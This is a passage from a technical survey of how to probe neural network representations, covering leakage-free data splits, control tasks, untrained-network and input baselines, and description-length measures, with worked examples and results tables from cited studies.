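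Removing exact duplicates does not prevent all leakage. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports that identical descriptions had inflated the accuracy of word-based text classifiers on purchasing records by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Grouping identical descriptions removed that inflation, but not the advantage from near-duplicates and shared brand names.

The effect varies in size and can be small. Jia and Mu inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and probed for whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. Keeping all the examples from one question in the same split changed the scores by at most 2 points.

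The labels were a larger problem. When a keyword rule supplied them, the probe's three-way accuracy was 99.9%. After a language model relabelled the examples, the same type of probe on the same vectors scored 75.0%. The keyword labels depended partly on the kind of error inserted, which the probe could detect. No split would have removed this shortcut, since it was present in every part of the data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats any near-perfect probe score as a warning sign for this reason. In that paper, one probe's ranking score fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after the text of both classes was given the same formatting.

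Testing a probe on data that the frozen model was trained on can also inflate its score. The 2023 decomposition measures this effect as the encoder generalization error. For DINO, test error would have been about 3 points lower on images the encoder had already seen.

### Choosing by test score, and unequal classes

A researcher who tries many layers, training lengths or probe sizes and reports the best test score will overstate the probe's accuracy, even if nothing leaks between the training and test sets. Suppose probes on 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 examples. Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 82.6% on average. In practice, probes on different layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't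 remove it. Stopping a probe's training at the epoch with the best test score inflates the result in the same way.

Unequal class sizes can also make accuracy look high. If 95% of examples in a two-class task have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label is 95% accurate without using Z. The label's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so even a perfect probe could show at most 0.29 bits of information about it. Usable information already accounts for class frequencies, but accuracy does not, so researchers who report accuracy need to include the score for always guessing the most common class, or weight the classes equally.

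### Splitting by demonstration or by task

What counts as a new example partly determines what a probe tests. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used linear probes to predict a number that rises towards 1 as a successful attempt nears its end and stays at 0 throughout a failed one. Their main dataset, LIBERO-Goal, had 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts.

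In one split, all the frames from a demonstration were in either the training set or the test set, but the same tasks appeared in both sets. In the other, the test tasks were absent from training. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains.

| Model and dataset | Split by demonstration | Split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.76 | 0.55 |
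| Random projection, LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| OpenVLA, CALVIN-D | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Pi0.5, RobotWin | 0.87 | −0.78 |

*Best layer or feature for each model under each split.*

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. A researcher who saw only the demonstration split on RobotWin might conclude that Pi0.5 has a general signal for success, whereas one who saw only the task split might conclude it has none.

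Sufficiency applies to a fixed distribution of inputs and labels, so the right split depends on that distribution. If it consists of new attempts at familiar tasks, the demonstration split is the right test, and high scores under it are not due to leakage. If it includes new tasks, the task split is the right test, and the training set has to cover many tasks to represent the new ones. But a low score under the task split doesn't show that information is missing, because the relationship between Z and success may differ from task to task. On LIBERO-Goal, task identity alone predicted almost nothing, and the probes may have learned what progress looks like in each task.

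The random projection, which was not trained to represent anything, reached an R² of 0.39 on unseen tasks, more than two-thirds of Pi0.5's. Zhang and colleagues report the layer with the best held-out score, sometimes a different one for each split, so selection probably biases the figures slightly upward.

### A sound protocol

The first step is to decide which new inputs the claim covers and group the data to match, by patient, recording, question, document or task. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends assigning each group to a side of the split by applying a fixed formula to the group's name. A random shuffle, even one with a fixed seed, can move old examples from one side to the other when the dataset grows.

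When similarity is a matter of degree, the researcher has to choose how different the test set should be from the training set. Lavertu and colleagues suggest measuring how close real future inputs are to the training data and giving the test set a similar spread of distances. A stricter split would make the test harder than the intended use and understate what the probe can do. To find out how much leakage a random split would cause, researchers can train the same probe on the same frozen vectors under a random split and under one that separates similar examples. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) uses this design on images of blood cells, grouped by patient. Because the vectors do not change, any difference in score comes from the probe and the split.

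The researcher must then make every choice without using the test set. In nested cross-validation, the researcher divides the groups into, say, five parts and holds one out. A second round of grouped splits within the other four is used to select the layer, the probe's size, the penalty on its weights and the number of training epochs. The chosen probe is then trained on all four parts and tested once on the fifth, and the procedure is repeated with each part as the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that any step that uses labels to select coordinates must also be confined to the training part. Accuracy above chance on random labels is a sign that this was done wrong.

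With five outer rounds, five inner rounds and 50 settings, this procedure requires training 1,250 probes before the final fits. Storing the vectors in advance makes that practical. Dubois and colleagues estimate that it cut the time to train an ImageNet probe from about 100 hours on a graphics processor to about ten minutes. If labels are plentiful, a single grouped split into training, validation and test sets is enough.

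Repeating the procedure with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on the probe's starting weights and on the split. In the peptide study, scores under the strictest split had standard deviations of 0.036 to 0.039 across ten seeds, so the linear probe's lead of 0.011 over the MLP is weak evidence that it is the better probe.

A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The researcher trains the probe on increasing amounts of data and plots its loss on the training set and on new examples. Suppose with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples the training loss rises from 0.05 to 0.22 to 0.28 bits, while the loss on new examples falls from 0.60 to 0.40 to 0.33. If each training run comes close to the best fit, the lowest loss for that probe family is probably between 0.28 and 0.33 bits. If the loss on new examples is still falling steeply at the largest training size, part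 of the measured deficit comes from a shortage of data. Online coding, a way of scoring probes by description length, adds up the losses along such a curve.

Finally, the score needs a confidence interval. For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 independent test examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points, so the 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. The interval is wider if errors are correlated within groups of examples. If the 1,000 examples are 20 frames from each of 50 recordings, and the correlation between errors within a recording is 0.5, it extends about 6 points either way. Resampling whole recordings instead of single frames gives an interval that accounts for this correlation. To estimate the information deficit, researchers should score the probe and the reference model on the same examples and calculate the interval from the difference in loss on each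 one. Both models often have high loss on the same examples, and taking the difference cancels this shared variation.

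## Probe capacity and control tasks

Even when its data split passes every check, a probe can score well mainly because of its own capacity. A powerful enough probe may work out the label from raw information that the model has only passed along. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task.

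In the exclusive-or example, Z holds only the two bits, and the MLP probe compares them to compute the label. Raw photographs are a more extreme case. A large network can learn to recognize dogs from pixels, even though the camera does no processing to identify dogs.

Using a strong probe doesn't weaken the claim that Z has kept the information, since computation on Z can't add any. The claim that a model represents a property is stronger, because it usually means that the model has worked out the property and stored it in a form that later layers could use. A strong probe's high score is weak evidence for this, because the probe could score just as high if the model had only copied its input.

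Researchers train the same probe on random labels, on vectors from an untrained network, or on the input itself to find out how much of a score comes from the probe.

### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. The real task was to label each word in a collection of news text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might become a preposition and "of" an adverb. They drew common labels more often than rare ones, so the random labels had about the same frequencies as the real ones.

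They then relabelled the text by giving each distinct word a random label. Every "dog", for example, received the same label whatever its context, in both the training and held-out sentences. They trained a new probe of the same kind and size on the same vectors with these random labels. To succeed, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember its label. It can only guess the label of a word missing from its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

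| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

*Accuracy on ELMo's first layer, in percent. Each MLP has one hidden layer.*

Replacing the linear probe with a large MLP added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small lead on the real task may come from its extra capacity.

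Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not raise selectivity. It discourages a probe from fitting patterns that fail on new examples, but a label memorized for a word is still correct when that word appears in a new sentence. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights could also raise it, but only at some settings.

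The number of weights is a poor guide to a probe's capacity. The rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with 10 hidden units both start by reducing each of ELMo's 1,024-number vectors to ten weighted sums, so each probe has about 10,700 weights. The MLP also applies a nonlinear function to the sums. That alone raised control accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6%, more than the full linear probe achieved with about 46,000 weights.

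On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the more accurate probe was the less selective one. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which rates pairs of words by weighted products of their coordinates, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may miss some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably prefer the MLP for this task.

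### The case for memorizing

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task has a trivial solution. A lookup table can store the label of every word in the training data and give the most common label to any other word. If 3% of the words in the test set are new and the most common label is right for 15% of them, the table scores about 97.5% with no learned weights. The control task also removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, because it gives "love" the same label whether the word is used as a noun or a verb.

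They also asked why memorizing should count against a probe. People learn a language partly by memorizing its words, and choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that memorize badly.

The disagreement is easier to see in log loss, where selectivity becomes the control loss minus the real loss. If Z identifies the word, it leaves no uncertainty about the control label, so the whole control loss is the probe's KL divergence:

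selectivity in log loss = control KL − H(Y|Z) − real KL

For a given representation, H(Y|Z) is fixed. Pimentel and colleagues would choose the probe with the lowest KL on the real task and ignore the control task. Selectivity also favours a high KL on the control task, which means a probe that is bad at memorizing. How well a probe memorizes doesn't affect how much Z holds about the real label, so Pimentel and colleagues are right to ignore the control when testing for sufficiency. But the control matters for the stronger claim, because a probe that cannot memorize word labels has to get its accuracy from something else in the vector, which may be a part of speech the model has worked out.

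The two groups interpreted the same mistakes differently. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate clues in a way that misrepresented what ELMo had encoded. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more complex probes made fewer mistakes overall, so a simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

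Zhu and Rudzicz argued that selectivity and the gain over a control function differ less than they seem to, because their errors as estimates of information are very similar when both are measured in log loss. In their experiments, however, rankings of probes by selectivity in accuracy correlated only weakly with rankings by gain in log loss (0.09 to 0.16 in three languages). Correlations were just as low (0.06 to 0.18) when the control stayed the same and only the score changed between accuracy and log loss. The choice of score may therefore matter as much as the choice of control.

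Selectivity can also be negative even when a representation holds plenty of relevant information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked probe selectivity during the training of two language models. For two measures of a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. These properties depend more on context than on the word, so the memorized labels were easier for the probes to predict than the real ones.

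### A prompt that memorizes

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that contradicts this. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen, placed 200 trainable vectors before the text, and read the label from the model's next-token prediction instead of training a classifier on its representations. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

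| Probe | GPT-2, real | GPT-2, control | Random weights, real | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

*Part-of-speech accuracy, in percent.*

Prompting was the worst of the three by selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. Results on the copy with random weights suggested the opposite, because prompting did hardly better than always guessing the most common label (12.58%), while the MLP still got almost half the words right.

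Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the network's weights were random. If the control task isolated the probe's own ability, changing the network would not affect control accuracy. The task instead measures how well a particular probe can identify words from a particular set of vectors and attach labels to them. With prompting, much of this processing happens inside GPT-2, because the trainable vectors change what every later layer computes.

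A high control score is also evidence about the representation. The MLP's 92.8% control accuracy on ELMo shows that the vectors retain enough information to identify most words.

### Vectors from an untrained network

For an untrained baseline, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on vectors from a network with the same architecture but random weights, then subtracts this probe's score from the score of the probe on the trained network. This removes whatever the probe can get from the input and the architecture without any training of the network, including anything the probe computes itself.

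Linear probes can recover a lot of information from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on artificial pictures. In one set, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Before any training, linear probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance is 4.3%. On ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. In another set, of coloured and textured shapes, probes could identify the colour perfectly from the same AlexNet layer and from ResNet-50, although accuracy fell in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers.

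When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to recognize one feature, probes for that feature became more accurate unless they were already perfect. Probes for the other features became less accurate but stayed above chance. For a feature the network was not trained to recognize, a probe can therefore score higher on the untrained network than on the trained one. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training.

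A random baseline's accuracy also depends on which parts of the model are randomized. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained vectors for single words and randomized only the layers that add context to them. Linear probes reached 96.3% on parts of speech with this baseline and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer. Control accuracy differed more, at 75.7% on the baseline and 65.2% on the second layer. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information there. Part-of-speech accuracy alone would not have shown this effect of training. Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, including its word vectors, and their baselines scored far lower.

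In log loss, the subtraction has an exact meaning. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues show that it estimates a difference in usable information:

baseline loss − probe loss = I_V(Z→Y) − I_V(B→Y)

Here B is the baseline vector. If the trained and untrained networks both keep every input distinct, their representations have the same mutual information with the label, and the difference measures only how much easier training made the label to read. A difference of zero is therefore not evidence that Z has lost information.

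A representation Z and a baseline B can hold different information even when the difference between their probe results is zero. Suppose the label consists of two independent random bits, and B gives the first while Z gives the second. Each provides 1 bit of information about the label, so the difference is zero, although Z supplies the bit that B lacks. *Conditional probing* therefore trains one probe on B alone and another on B and Z together. In this example, adding Z lowers the loss by 1 bit.

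### How many untrained networks?

An untrained network's score depends on its random starting weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In half of the six models, untrained copies classified sleep stages at least as well as the trained ones, and the same was true for emotions. But the scores of two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in the worst case they were 0.857 and 0.741. On another task, detecting the brain's response to a stimulus, most of the gains from training were between 0.032 and 0.065, so comparing against a single untrained copy could easily hide or exaggerate such a gain.

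*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison between trained and untrained models into a significance test, using 100 untrained copies of BERT. To get the p-value, it counts the untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained model, adds one, and divides by 101, so the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

With 1,000 sentences from film reviews, linear probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the untrained copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already easy to read from the vectors of single words.

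Comparing linear and nonlinear probes before and after training can show what kind of structure the training added. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) did this for networks that classify events in nuclear physics detectors. Untrained networks already did far better than a naive classifier. For one of the two experiments, the nonlinear probe's advantage over the linear probe grew with training, so a linear probe alone would have missed some of what the network had learned.

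### Predicting the label from the input

A third baseline leaves the network out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains predictors on a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences, and calls their score the floor. The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input, and the result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

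Garg applied this to four well-known studies of language models, setting the ceiling to 1 throughout. One study had probed a chatbot for its users' age, gender, education and social class. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier that used only word counts from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The probes' scores are still good evidence that the vectors kept the clues in the text, but little evidence that the model had drawn conclusions about its users.

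Other findings held up better. Letter sequences in place names predicted the places' coordinates around the world with an R² of 0.61, and probes on Llama-2 recovered 63% to 77% of the variance that the letter sequences left unexplained. Within New York City, letter sequences scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger one, so there was no clear evidence of a map of the city. Probes that classify statements as true or false did well even when Garg's baseline was at chance. After training on number comparisons, they judged translations from Spanish with 97% accuracy, against 49% for the baseline.

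Garg's baseline for Othello-GPT predicted the colour of each square from which player had placed the disc there, ignoring all later flips, and was 80% accurate. The linear probe for black and white was 74% accurate, so it gave no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. A nonlinear probe closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. A linear probe closed 92% of it when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

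These figures depend on the floor, and a better predictor using the same description could raise it. The floor matters only for claims about what the model has computed. Tests of sufficiency compare the probe's performance with the ceiling instead.

### Random labels that never recur

Researchers still use random labels to check nonlinear probes, but these checks don't always measure capacity. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed the robot policy Pi0.5 for task progress, defined as the fraction of an attempt remaining. They trained probes with no hidden layer and with hidden layers of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 units, first on the true labels and then on shuffled ones. The gap between results on true and shuffled labels remained large even for the widest probes, and they concluded that progress is a meaningful property of the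 layer.

Unlike Hewitt and Liang, Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled the labels across all the stored vectors, so a random label was not tied to anything that appears again in a new attempt. No probe of any size can predict such labels on held-out data. If progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best strategy is to guess 0.5 every time, which gives an average error of 0.25. A gap between the scores on true and shuffled labels in held-out attempts therefore shows that the true labels are predictable, which the ordinary score had already shown. A gap on the training data would be more informative, because a large enough probe could memorize the shuffled labels there.

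They compared linear probes on Pi0.5's vectors with linear probes on the raw observations. They trained the probes on 50 attempts at adding a condiment to a dish and tested them on 100 attempts from outside the training distribution. The probes on Pi0.5's vectors predicted progress, which cannot exceed 1, with an R² of 0.807 and an average error of 0.103. The probes on the raw observations had an R² of −2,628 and an average error of 12. The observations must hold at least as much information about progress as the vectors the policy computes from them, so the policy had made progress much easier for a linear probe to read. A nonlinear probe on the observations might have narrowed the difference.

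*Reasoning Theater* (2026) has a similar problem. It predicts a reasoning model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to chance. The paper infers that the successful probe reads out information already in the representation and does no separate computation. But a probe trained on random labels has nothing to learn, so it would fail however much computation it could do.

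*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* includes such a case in its tasks about short word sequences, where no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control R² was below zero throughout, so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the number of characters in a text, omits control tasks on the grounds that a probe cannot memorize character counts from surface forms. Whether this is true depends on the split, because a word that appears in both sets has the same letters each time.

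A control task can also be too easy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, MLP probes for an object's colour scored above 88% on all six models, where an answer counted as correct if it was among the probe's top ten. Only about eight colours occurred, so a probe could do well just by learning which ones they were. Probes on the control labels scored about the same, so the high scores were not evidence that the probes had found the colour. The paper also concludes that none of the decoders tested could recover the colour. The matching scores are weak evidence for that, because a probe that had found the colour could not have scored much higher than the control.

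### Position and content

A vector usually encodes its position in the text, and some labels are more common at some positions than others. A probe can then score well by using position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed two controls for this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

In one experiment, researchers had language models reason in writing through questions from 25 tasks and stored the vector at each step. They then copied one vector at a time into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labeled the vector by whether that run gave the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to right answers more often than later ones, so a vector's position alone helped predict its label.

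The first control assigned the same random label to all vectors at the same position. Positions recur in new questions, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so a probe can learn these labels if it can identify a vector's position. In the second control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. This preserved each position's true success rate, which was all a probe could learn.

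| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

*Ranking score of linear probes on held-out questions, averaged over 25 tasks. Chance is 0.5.*

Success rates by position account for little of the real score (last column). The probe with real labels beat the one with shuffled labels on all 25 tasks for both models, though its lead was only 0.042 for Qwen on judging causes.

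*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related control on small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. The control gives each text the full sequence of labels from another text, so any pattern that depends on position is preserved. On the bracket task, control probes were right about 24% of the time, the same as a predictor that uses only position, while the real probes reached 100%.

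A probe could use question difficulty as a shortcut, as well as position. Some questions in Mehrafarin and Konstas's data are probably so easy that vectors from almost any point in the reasoning lead to the right answer. A probe that recognized these questions would score well on the real labels and fail on both controls. To test for this, a researcher could measure how well the probe ranks vectors from the same question.

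## Scores that count the effort of decoding

A control task shows how well a probe can memorize, but researchers must still compare that figure with the probe's score on the real task. Description length combines the two in one number, which increases with the probe's mistakes and with the effort of learning to avoid them, measured in weights or in examples.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the idea with a sender and a receiver. Both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the true label a probability p, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. The length of the message is then the probe's total log loss. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.

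The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the message must convey the probe as well as the labels. Voita and Titov use two codes that do this.

### Paying for weights or for examples

The variational code sends the probe's weights first. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior α, which is a probability distribution over weights. The sender then picks a second distribution β, which specifies the trained weights only as precisely as good predictions require:

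length = KL(β‖α) + average total log loss of probes drawn from β

A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior distribution, so it takes no bits to send. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Training minimizes the total number of bits for the weights and the labels, so making a weight more precise is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weight.

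In the online code, the sender and receiver first agree on the type of probe, its starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at log₂ K bits each. Both sides now have the same labelled examples, so they can train the same probe without sending its weights. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until every label has been sent. After the first block, each label's code length is therefore the probe's loss on that label before training on it. Voita and Titov sent 0.1% of the labels first and roughly doubled the total at each step, so their last probe trained on half the data and predicted the other half.

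### An online code by hand

Suppose there are 16 examples, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1. Representation A copies the label. Representation B is one of eight symbols, four that occur only with label 0 and four that occur only with label 1. Both representations determine the label, so both have an information deficit of zero.

The probe is a table of counts. For each value of Z, it gives a label the probability (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of times that value has occurred and c is the number of those times it had that label. The sender transmits blocks of 4, 4 and 8 labels. The two labels are equally common in every block, and each of B's symbols appears once in the first eight examples and once in the last eight.

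| Block | Labels | A: probability of true label | A: bits | B: probability of true label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 4.00 | 1/2 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 1.66 | 1/2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 5/6 | 2.10 | 2/3 | 4.68 |
| Total | 16 | | 7.76 | | 12.68 |

In the second block, the table already has two examples of each value of A, but all four of B's symbols are new. By the end, it predicts every label correctly from either representation, so final accuracy would be the same for both. B takes 4.92 more bits because the table has to learn eight separate facts instead of two.

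*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the part of the message length due to learning as the area between a learning curve and the loss at which it levels off. Here both curves would level off at zero, so the whole message length would be due to learning.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task of predicting parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, with real tags and with a random tag for each word. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the message contained about 950,000 labels.

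| Vectors | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

*Accuracy in percent, code lengths in kilobits.*

On layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the online code is more than five times as long for the random tags. It takes about 0.10 bits per word for the real tags and 0.55 for the random ones, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe. Accuracy is measured after the probe has trained on all 950,000 words and memorized most of the random tags. The online code also includes the losses from earlier in training, which are higher for the random tags because the probe has to learn each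 word's tag separately, while a few examples of the real tags are enough to learn a pattern that covers many nouns.

With the variational code, the probe for the real tags is also smaller than the probe for the random tags. Training removed units that saved fewer bits than it took to describe them. For the real tags on layer 1, it left 664 of the 1,024 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. For the random tags, it left 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units.

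Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. The online and variational codes mostly agreed with each other, although Voita and Titov note that Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes much longer than online ones for image classifiers. The codes also disagreed in Voita and Titov's own results when they compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. The task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

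Layer 0 of ELMo contains vectors for single words, without context. In eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They conclude that accuracy gives the wrong answer and code length the right one. That is true if the question is which labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, but accuracy is the better test of sufficiency. A random tag depends only on the word, so if no two words share a vector, layer 0 is sufficient for the random tags, even though their code is longer. It is insufficient for the real tags because the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which the layer 0 vector doesn't include.

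### Splitting the bill

The expected loss of each probe in the online code is H(Y|Z) plus that probe's KL divergence, so for n labels:

expected online code = n × H(Y|Z) + sum of the KL divergences

Only the first term depends on how much information Z holds. The second is the extra code length from having to learn the probe, including from having no probe for the first block. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) measures this term as the excess over the code length of the fully trained model, and treats it as a penalty for complexity.

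Neither term can be negative, so a short code is good evidence that Z is nearly sufficient. On layer 1, the real tags take about 0.10 bits per word to encode, so apart from sampling error, H(Y|Z) is at most 0.10 bits, and so is the deficit. The final probe's loss on new examples would usually give a tighter bound, because it excludes the losses of the early probes. A long code may mean that information is missing from Z or only that the labels are hard to learn, and the total length doesn't distinguish between the two.

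Researchers often report a ratio instead of the total code length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the code length without a probe by the online code length, and uses the result to compare how strongly the vectors encode features of speech sounds in different languages. The ratio adjusts for differences in dataset size, but a larger dataset still spreads the extra code length needed for learning over more labels.

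### Rankings that change with the data

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that code length depends on the number of examples available, so adding examples may change which representation scores best.

They illustrate this with parity, which extends the exclusive-or to more bits. The input is 50 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. One representation is the 50 bits themselves, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong one time in ten. The first has a deficit of zero and the second a deficit of 0.47 bits.

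With the noisy copy, each label adds 0.47 bits to the code, assuming that the receiver knows the error rate. With the 50 bits, a probe can find the hidden subset by solving linear equations. Each new label adds 1 bit if it supplies an independent equation and nothing if it follows from earlier labels, so the code is never longer than 50 bits. With 100 labels, the noisy copy has the shorter code, at 47 bits against 50. With 200 labels, it has the longer one, at 94 bits against 50. The ranking by accuracy changes at about 50 labels. The ranking by code length changes later, at about 107, because the code length still includes the bits used to encode the early labels. An MLP trained in the usual way would probably need far more examples to find the subset.

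Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on other pictures, and vectors from an autoencoder trained on the digits.

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Code, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Code, 31,936 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on other pictures | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
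| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 |

*Losses and online code lengths in nats.*

The autoencoder's vectors had the lowest loss and shortest code with 60 examples, but the highest loss with 31,936. The online code for parts of speech was shortest on ELMo's layer 0 with 461 examples, but it was shortest on layer 1 with 474,838.

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first choose a target loss ε and then measure what it takes to reach it. One measure is the sample complexity, the smallest number of examples with which a probe's expected loss on new data is at most ε. The other is the surplus description length, which adds up how far the loss exceeds the target along the way:

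surplus = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples. Once the loss falls to the target and stays at or below it, more data does not change either measure. If the loss never reaches the target with the available data, the researcher can report only a lower bound.

With a target of 0.1 nats, the network's vectors needed 3,395 examples and had a surplus of 261 nats, while the pixels needed 31,936 examples and had a surplus of 1,837 nats. The autoencoder's vectors did not reach the target, so their surplus was at least 1,705 nats, and ranking them against the pixels would take more data. The pixels are the input itself, so their deficit is zero by definition, yet they needed more than nine times as many examples as the network's vectors.

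The target loss ε can also connect these measures to sufficiency. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw input, which is the reference model of the earlier sections. If a probe on Z reaches that loss, then H(Y|Z) ≤ ε. Subtracting H(Y|X) from both sides shows that the deficit is at most the reference model's own KL divergence. This bound follows from reaching the target, and the number of examples needed to reach it adds nothing about sufficiency.

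A target equal to H(Y|X) itself would be stricter. A representation with any deficit could never reach it, so its surplus would be infinite. But a sufficient representation could also have an infinite surplus. In the hand-worked example, the best loss is zero and representation A's excess loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of its excess losses grows without limit.

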